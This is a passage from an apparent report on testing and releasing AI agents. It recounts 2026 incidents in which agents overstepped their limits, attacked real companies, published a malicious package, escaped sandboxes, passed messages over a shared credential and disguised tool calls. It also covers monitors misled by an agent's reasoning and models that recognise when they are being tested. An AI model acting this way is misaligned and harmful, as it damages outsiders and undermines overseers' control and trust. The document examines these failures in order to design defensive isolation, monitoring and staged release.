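The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues against treating these failures as the same. The but-for test supports this, because the same change gives a different answer in each case.

| Change | Tests built by Irregular | UK AISI's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block internet access | Prevents all four of Anthropic's incidents | Prevents the actions, but also the downloads that the access was for | Already in place, and the agents got around it |
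| State exactly what is in scope | Probably prevents some | Might prevent some, though the prompt already set some limits | Unlikely to help, since agents joined the attack after recognising that it was out of scope |
| Make sure the task can be solved | Removes the trigger for the research model | Removes a possible trigger in some runs | Removes the trigger for many of the agents |

Irregular and Anthropic needed to find an open connection that they thought was closed. UK AISI had to reconsider a risk it had accepted when models were weaker, and it now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation. OpenAI needed a second barrier that would hold when the first failed.

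The most common factor in these failures is an agent that got stuck on its task. Testers can reduce this risk by checking that each task is solvable, which takes little effort and doesn't make the test less realistic. This check would not have prevented every failure, since some occurred in UK AISI runs with solvable tasks.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told to attack and that there was no internet, so they arguably had reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

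In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the first explanation. It said it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed from what they said they believed. It now found that the models showed biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way favours carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic still held that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

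Most of the evidence for the two faults concerns Mythos 5.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning only three times, about 1% of the total. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

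Researchers also went back to chosen points in the transcript, changed what the agent had just read and let the model continue. At one point, where the agent was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, clues that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of replays with or without the clues.

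This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the agent had acted only because it thought the internet was fake, it should have acted less often when it said the internet might be real. Mythos 5 went ahead when it had good reason to suspect it would do real harm, but it stopped when it was certain. When the researchers added a line stating that the address was live on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

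Researchers interrupted the transcript at different points to ask the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the agent said yes in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that the people running the test would not read its answer, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. These answers are weaker evidence than the replays because they changed with the wording of the question.

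One interpretability tool turns a model's internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 steps where the agent wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up claims, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive on its own, but the case for biased reasoning doesn't depend on it.

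The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clear statement of scope might have stopped it.

The research model's decision to stop was mostly luck, and that single run made the newest model look safer than it was. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the moment the model recognised the company, the model stopped within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further 10 actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the agent might have continued indefinitely.

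All the replays begin partway through a transcript, so the agent may continue partly because it has already started. Another Claude model often simulated the results of the agent's tool calls, and language models graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, so the gap between 11% and 88% is more reliable than either number.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's account

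Anthropic trained the models, ran the tests and wrote both explanations, so someone else needs to check its account. In September Anthropic said that METR would investigate all four incidents under an agreement that gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

METR did publish a different review of Anthropic in October, which people could easily mistake for this one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their conclusions solely on the company's August risk report. Their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, does not verify the replays.

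The closest thing to independent confirmation comes from UK AISI's study of its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its human targets as simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The team found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers. A second organisation studying a different incident thus found the same pattern, although a model may behave differently in reality than in a simulation.

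Anthropic also replayed UK AISI's transcripts. According to Kumari, when replayed from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. The set-up was the same for all four, so the difference comes from the models. This is good evidence that a better model would have made the incident less likely, but isolation is just as necessary. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

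### A checklist for isolating a test

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general.) The guidance lists ten practices, which are voluntary and fairly broad. The checks below are narrower and follow from the three cases.

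| Check | The environment passes if |
|---|---|
| Network paths | Nothing in it can reach an outside address, except those on a written list |
| Names | No fictional company, domain or package name belongs to anyone real, and the agent could not register one |
| Scope | The prompt lists the systems, accounts and people the agent may act on, and what it says about internet access is true |
| Task | Someone has solved it by the intended route, and the agent can end the run if it gets stuck |
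| Credentials | Each run has its own, which work only inside the environment and expire with the run |
| Live monitoring | A deliberate connection to an outside test address promptly alerts someone who can stop the run |
| Stop conditions | A written list states which events stop every run, and who may restart them |
| Notification | A named person must contact affected outsiders by a set deadline |

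**Network paths.** The tester should try to reach a harmless outside address they control from every machine in the environment, including the targets, and with every credential the agent might find there. An environment with six machines and four kinds of exit (direct connections, name lookups, web proxies and package downloads) requires 24 attempts, plus more to test the credentials. A script can repeat them before each batch of runs in case someone has changed a setting.

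This check would probably have found the open connections in Irregular's environments, but not the unknown flaw in Artifactory. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the American guidance tells operators to expect agents to find such flaws frequently. The guidance recommends single-use infrastructure and a monitored gateway that allows traffic only to approved destinations. If each of OpenAI's agents had had its own temporary package store, they could not have used the store to exchange messages. A gateway running different software from the store might have stopped them when the store failed.

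Irregular now wants testers to recheck names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. A domain ending in ".test" avoids the problem because internet standards reserve that ending and nobody can register it, but it makes the exercise look artificial. The check also has to cover unclaimed names, since Mythos 5 was able to take the package name it used because nobody owned it.

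Telling an agent that it has no internet access, when it does, gives it a reason to treat real systems as fake. Even an accurate statement of scope loses much of its effect within a few steps. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so stating the scope once in the first prompt is weak protection. The harness can repeat the statement, but a network rule should enforce the scope.

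Letting the agent give up seems to work better. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay from the point where its target shut down, the model gave up within four steps.

OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credential, which the agents used to leave one another messages and later to gain administrator rights. Separate, short-lived credentials would have limited this and made it possible to tell which agent did what. They would not stop an agent from using passwords that strangers have left exposed online, which only the network boundary can prevent.

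Monitoring a hacking test live is difficult because nearly everything the agent is supposed to do looks like an attack. Irregular found that most existing monitoring tools flag these legitimate steps. In an isolated environment, checking where the agent connects works better than checking what it does, since any connection to an outside address that isn't on the allowed list is wrong, whatever its purpose. UK AISI discovered its incident this way when general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, three days after the activity began.

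A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistakes. One that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's argument that everything was simulated. Transcripts can be false too. Agents had disguised some of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The tester therefore needs network logs that the agent can't alter.

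**Stop conditions.** UK AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of the alert. OpenAI's responders received an alert on 27 June but let the test continue, which is easier to do when nobody has decided in advance what should stop it. A simple rule would be that any contact with an unlisted outside system stops every run in that environment until someone has explained the contact. Restarting needs a rule too. The American guidance asks operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before they restart, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

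When several organisations are involved in one test, each may assume that another will tell the victims. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models on 29 July. UK AISI found its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August.

Notification took much longer in other cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach involving a government health portal. The article also criticises the American guidance for addressing the organisations that train and test agents while overlooking the outsiders those agents may harm. Outsiders can't prepare for a test they don't know about, so the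 contract between the developer and the tester has to include a duty to notify them.

That contract should also require a record of how the tester configured each run, including the network settings and the environment version. SC Media points out that a tester may discover a faulty set-up months later and be unable to tell which customers' runs used it. Nobody would then know which customers' logs to search for victims.

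## How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

Isolating a test protects outsiders, but it also makes the test less like the agent's real work. Results from the shop's copy are useful only if they help predict what the agent will do with live orders. The agent may look more dangerous than it will be in use if it is tested without its usual safeguards, or safer if it is tested only on short, tidy tasks.

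### Differences between the test and the job

Permissions are the easiest difference to check. If the agent can't delete orders in the copy but inherits that right from a staff group in the live shop, 500 clean runs are no evidence about whether it will delete live orders. A tester can also make the opposite mistake by leaving in the copy an administrator's token that the live system lacks, then counting its misuse as a likely failure. Differences in the data are harder to spot. A tester who invents 50 customers will probably give each one a complete address and a single account. Live records contain duplicates and half-finished returns, and unexpected states like these can start a failure without any attacker.

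Testers remove safeguards when they measure dangerous abilities, so their results can overstate the risk to the public. Anthropic checked this by running its products' safeguards on the transcripts of three of its 2026 incidents. The classifiers that block hacking requests in its released models triggered on the opening instructions in all three. When Anthropic ran them on only the agent's actions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

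Claude Code's auto mode was less consistent. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. This may be because the internal model's run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. Evaluators therefore can't assume a safeguard would have caught a failure without testing it on that failure.

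Test tasks are also unusual by design. To estimate harm in use, an evaluator has to weight each kind of task by how often it occurs:

harm rate in use = sum of (share of all tasks × harm rate on that kind of task)

Tests usually measure how often an agent causes harm on a few difficult kinds of task, but not how often those tasks come up in use. Suppose the shop's agent does something harmful in 31% of impossible tasks with unclear limits, and never otherwise. With the same test result, the shop should expect about four harmful actions a month if 1 in 1,000 of its 12,000 monthly requests is such a task, but only about one every two years if 1 in 100,000 is.

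Short tests can also miss failures that occur late in long runs. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found a real company with a similar name and attacked it. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have missed the attack. Even if the risk per action stayed constant, longer runs would go wrong more often. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per action, a run of 50 actions goes wrong 0.05% of the time and a run of 2,000 actions about 2% of the time. The risk per action probably also rises as an agent runs out of legitimate things to try.

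### Failures too rare to appear

The formula for repeated attacks also applies to test runs. If an agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a tester has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 independent runs. A million runs after release should produce about 100 failures.

The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out a given failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To put the rate below *p* with 95% confidence, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

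*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

For *p* = 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 runs.

| Test runs | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs | If every run is clean, the failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 330 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to test before a release, and in that time it runs at least thousands of simulations across several models. With 3,000 runs of one model, it would have about a three in four chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

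Published rates also depend on which runs people count. In July Anthropic reported six incident runs among the 141,006 it had reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six were attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so counting them as one incident gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000. The search had also missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. These results are compatible because Anthropic's figures cover many models and exercises, while the Institute's figure covers one model on a few exercises that turned out to provoke this behaviour.

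The 30,000 runs must also be independent and representative, which is harder to achieve than running enough of them. Suppose 1 in 10,000 situations always causes a failure and the rest never do. A tester who runs 50 situations 600 times each has 30,000 runs, but only a 0.5% chance of including a situation that causes a failure. Running 30,000 different situations once each would give a 95% chance.

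### What the tests of Mythos 5 missed

Repeating tests does not reveal a failure if nobody thought to test the situation that causes it. Before its 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which a hacking exercise showed signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. It also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The tests had therefore found the type of fault but not how severe it could be. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

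The tests were also not precise enough to guide a choice between two versions of the model. Anthropic trained the first version partly on tasks that rewarded it for respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response was to give up. It trained the second without these tasks and also penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

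Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 worse behaved. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midway point with more of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it decided to leave out the tasks.

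Anthropic has since added the missing situations to its tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on publishing harmful content to public package registries, which is what Mythos 5 did in its first incident. These additions should catch a repeat of that incident, but they cover a failure that has already happened. Anthropic says in its assessment that building tests that reliably find every failure before release is an unsolved problem, because the range of conditions is so large. It expects the problem to get harder as models become better at recognising tests and their actions become too sophisticated to simulate realistically.

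### Recreating the incidents in simulation

To find out how common the behaviour was, Anthropic recreated the summer's incidents with an automated auditor, a language model that simulates the people and systems the agent deals with. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the agent could solve the task only by going outside the stated limits, onto a simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system.

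In the sandbox scenario, the agent had ordinary software or data work that it could finish only by getting past its sandbox. The last scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, with exploits made easy so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill.

| Model | Severe harm, capture-the-flag | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
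|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic had considered roughly comparable before release. The rates for Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%) are far lower than Mythos 5's 82%, but no better than those for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every replication, but in its own chart Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in the sandbox scenario, and all the models tied at zero in the Hugging Face scenario.

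Anthropic considers the behaviour in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The sandbox results weaken that claim, because most of the models tried to leave the sandbox in at least a quarter of runs while working on tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system administration.

A model that never misbehaves in one test may still do so in a similar one. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in this test, but in the separate test of a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios.

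Anthropic also ran the Hugging Face scenario on a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting credit by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. That variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. This shows that the scenario can detect a model that is prone to attack, which helps in interpreting the production models' zeros, since a badly built scenario could also produce them. The margin of error for the variant's rate, 26% to 52%, suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, zero attacks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

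Anthropic cautions that the capture-the-flag rates may not reflect how often misconduct occurs in real use. The auditor actively tries to draw out misconduct, so it probably finds more than a fixed environment would. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear authority arise in real work.

Another problem with these simulations is that models can correctly recognise them, and Anthropic notes that believing a situation is simulated seems to make harmful actions more likely. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had described something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of the harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Some simulations contained clues, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written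 them. A harmful action is less worrying if the model took it because it correctly recognised a simulation than if it mistook a real situation for one.

Misconduct in tests that a model believes are simulated still matters, since Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute saw the same pattern in their own replications, and they recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

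They also edited the summary of progress that Mythos 5 received to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In Anthropic's replays of the package incident, however, a line stating that the address was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route. The effect of such evidence seems to depend on the scenario and the wording, so it is risky to predict behaviour in use from either experiment alone.

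### When a model infers that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's inference, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The model may then behave better because it infers that someone will judge its conduct, or worse because it infers that nothing in the test has real consequences.

This makes the improvement in newer models hard to explain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found much less of the behaviour in newer models. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of severe harm in Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, but Anthropic had also reported that it mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models,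 so its low rate may come from better judgement, suspicion that it was being tested, or both.

Models can usually tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

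These scores measure an ability, not how often a model thinks about tests unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. They also depend on the method. A fixed set of questions underestimated some models by up to 0.08, and every judge rated transcripts written by one Claude model as more like real use, whatever their origin. If an evaluator's real transcripts come from a different model than its test transcripts, the judge may be detecting the writing model's style.

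Searching a transcript for remarks such as "this looks like a test" is not enough to rule out that a model recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. For all six, the researchers could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one.

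What a model says about being tested is also a poor guide to its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal representation of being tested does change its behaviour, including how often it complies with harmful requests. These findings are compatible if the remarks and the internal representation are largely separate, as Heidari and colleagues' results suggest. If so, evaluators can't correct for awareness just by discarding runs in which the model mentions a test.

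When a model appears to recognise that it is being tested, evaluators can decline to draw a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That was honest, but it left the developer with less evidence about the model. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a test environment that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish its transcripts from real use. They still list evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios among the study's limitations.

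Li and colleagues recommend measuring awareness routinely and publishing it with the safety results. The shop could measure it by showing a fresh copy of the model 100 test transcripts and 100 real ones, all from the same agent, and asking it which are tests. If it labels 98 of the test transcripts and 5 of the real ones as tests, the shop should make its test requests more like its customers' emails before relying on the results.

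### OpenAI's simulated deployments

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT. The method starts from real conversations instead of invented tasks designed to be realistic.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a city's population and then for 12% of it. The method gives the unreleased GPT-5.4 the conversation up to the user's last message and has it write a new reply in place of GPT-5.2's. OpenAI repeats this for a large random sample of recent conversations, after removing identifying details and excluding users who have not allowed such use of their data. Another model then checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, OpenAI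 runs the same checks on the new model's real replies to measure the forecast's accuracy.

The team tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. It finalized its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release and after one improvement to the method, but before looking at the real results. The other forecasts were retrospective. The table shows two of the better GPT-5.4 forecasts and two of the worst, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

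| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI traced most of its large forecasting errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 redo GPT-5.4's own conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates, some rates were still far off. If the simulation had copied the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

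When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, did so in 7.

Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale), but some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so any forecast that ranks them correctly will have a high correlation. A tougher comparison is with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

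The simulation largely avoided evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. Many of the conventional tests were recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 27% of runs on one test suite for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

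Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because a tool's correct response depends on files, databases and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. It gave that model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

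A judge model then tried to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, which is close to chance. This is encouraging, but a convincing simulation can still be inaccurate. For example, a simulated database could report that a deletion failed when the real one would have carried it out, and the judge might find both responses plausible. The paper includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but doesn't compare them with what GPT-5.5 later did. The more established results come from chat, where the method generates only one new reply per conversation, so they are not evidence about runs of thousands of actions.

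The method also can't detect behaviour that is absent from its sample. With about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, OpenAI set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at roughly 1 in 35,000, assuming that its audit finds anything that occurs at least ten times. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is again about 9.5%. Old conversations also can't show how a model will use tools that were created later.

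Companies without OpenAI's data can still use the idea. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The shop is better placed than most outsiders because it has its own customers' emails. It could restore the copy to its state on a given morning, replace names and addresses, and let the new agent handle that day's requests.

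### What a clean test allows an evaluator to say

Suppose the shop's agent handles 3,000 requests drawn at random from last month's, with the permissions and safeguards it will have in use, and issues no wrong refunds. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that this version will issue a wrong refund less than once in 1,000 requests, if future requests resemble last month's and the copy behaves like the live shop. At 12,000 requests a month, that still allows up to 12 wrong refunds a month.

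The evaluator can't conclude that the agent is safe, or that it would behave as well with broader permissions. The 3,000 ordinary requests also don't support any claim about attackers, who will look for the rare email that works. If the model could easily recognise the requests as tests, the evaluator should report this and treat the 1 in 1,000 rate as applying only to tests.

A test's starting point can also affect whether it reveals a difference between models. UK AISI found no cases of the models it tested sabotaging AI research unprompted. But when it started them partway through a sabotage attempt, Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

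One wrong refund in 3,000 test runs shows that the agent can issue one under those conditions. The evaluator should check whether the same conditions can occur in the live shop before dismissing the failure as a product of the test.

Experience after release can add to the evidence from tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. However, weeks of use, like tests, may not include the rare situations in which a model fails, and people may not notice or report a failure. Evidence from use also applies only to the version in use, so some testing has to be repeated for a new model, tool or permission.

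## Releasing in stages, monitoring and retesting

Tests before release cover one version of an agent under conditions the testers thought of. The shop can rely less on these tests by first giving the agent work where mistakes do little harm, then adding permissions as evidence from real use builds up.

### Turning the findings into a decision

The permission review, the data check and the behaviour tests measure different things. Averaging their results into one score would be a mistake, because an agent that resists 99% of attacks can still send customers' addresses to the wrong people during ordinary work.

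Some findings should stop a release on their own, such as a permission that still works when the shop meant to withhold it, or a planted marker record that reaches a forbidden destination. These faults can usually be fixed before release. Behaviour tests can't show that the risk is zero, so the shop has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose the evidence supports only the claim that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 200 refunds wrong. If the agent issues 600 refunds a month, each capped at $50, the shop should expect to lose at most $150 a month. It may well accept that loss, but it shouldn't accept the same error rate for deleting customers' accounts.

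The shop writes down the conditions for each step before the agent starts, because staff who have come to rely on it will be tempted to excuse its mistakes.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for starting | Condition for withdrawing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up orders and deliveries for staff | Every withheld permission fails by every route, and no marker record reaches a forbidden destination | The agent reads a data store that isn't on its list, or a working credential turns up in a transcript |
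| Drafts | Write replies and propose refunds, which an employee approves or rejects | Four weeks of read-only use with a complete log, and no test attack puts another customer's data in a draft | Another customer's data appears in a draft, or staff approve more than 1 in 10 deliberately planted errors |
| Small refunds | Issue refunds of up to $50 alone, at most 40 a day | 600 refund drafts in a row with no errors, and a successful drill in which staff cut off the agent's access | Hostile text causes any refund, 3 refunds in a month are wrong, or the log has a gap |

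Withdrawing access returns the agent to the previous stage, or switches it off if it is still at the first. The payment service should enforce this by refusing the agent's credential.

The shop can check its two numerical conditions for refunds by calculating how they would affect a good agent and a bad one. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 1 in 1,000 refunds wrong has about a 2% chance of making at least 3 errors in a month of 600 refunds, so it would rarely lose access. An agent that gets 1 in 100 wrong has a 94% chance of losing access. The starting condition is harsher on the better agent, which has only a 55% chance of producing 600 correct drafts in a row. The shop could therefore also accept 950 drafts with one error, which supports the same claim that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 200 refunds wrong.

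The drafts are useful evidence only if someone judges them properly, because a wrong draft that an employee approves without reading looks the same in the log as a correct one. The shop can plant some wrong drafts, keep them from reaching customers, and count how many the staff reject. A second person should also check a sample of the approved drafts.

Even then, good drafts don't guarantee good behaviour at the next stage. An employee who corrects a draft also prevents the mistake's consequences, whereas an agent working alone has to deal with the results of its own errors. Attackers also have more to gain once an email can trigger a payment without a person's approval. The shop might begin by letting the agent issue refunds for a tenth of requests and keeping the rest as drafts.

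### The joint government guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to roll them back. It also recommends that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with CISA and the NSA, and six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released it jointly on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

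The shop's plan follows this advice, but the shop has to choose its own numbers. The guidance doesn't specify how many correct drafts justify a new permission, and no single number would suit both a shop and a power station. It also includes no measurements of how much each of its many recommended practices reduces harm, so a company with a small budget gets little help choosing among them.

Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but the shop's agent reads names and home addresses from the first day. The same document also covers agents that take high-stakes actions, and requires human approval for them, so the shop could treat the restriction as a default and record its reasons for departing from it. However, it can't claim to have fully followed the guidance.

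One of the guidance's scenarios resembles the shop's case. A company's support agent looks up account information, and the company adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over that component while the agent still relies on permission decisions stored at start-up, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Stored decisions would also undermine a staged release, because an agent could keep issuing refunds after the shop withdrew permission. The drill before the refund stage should therefore cut off access while the agent is working.

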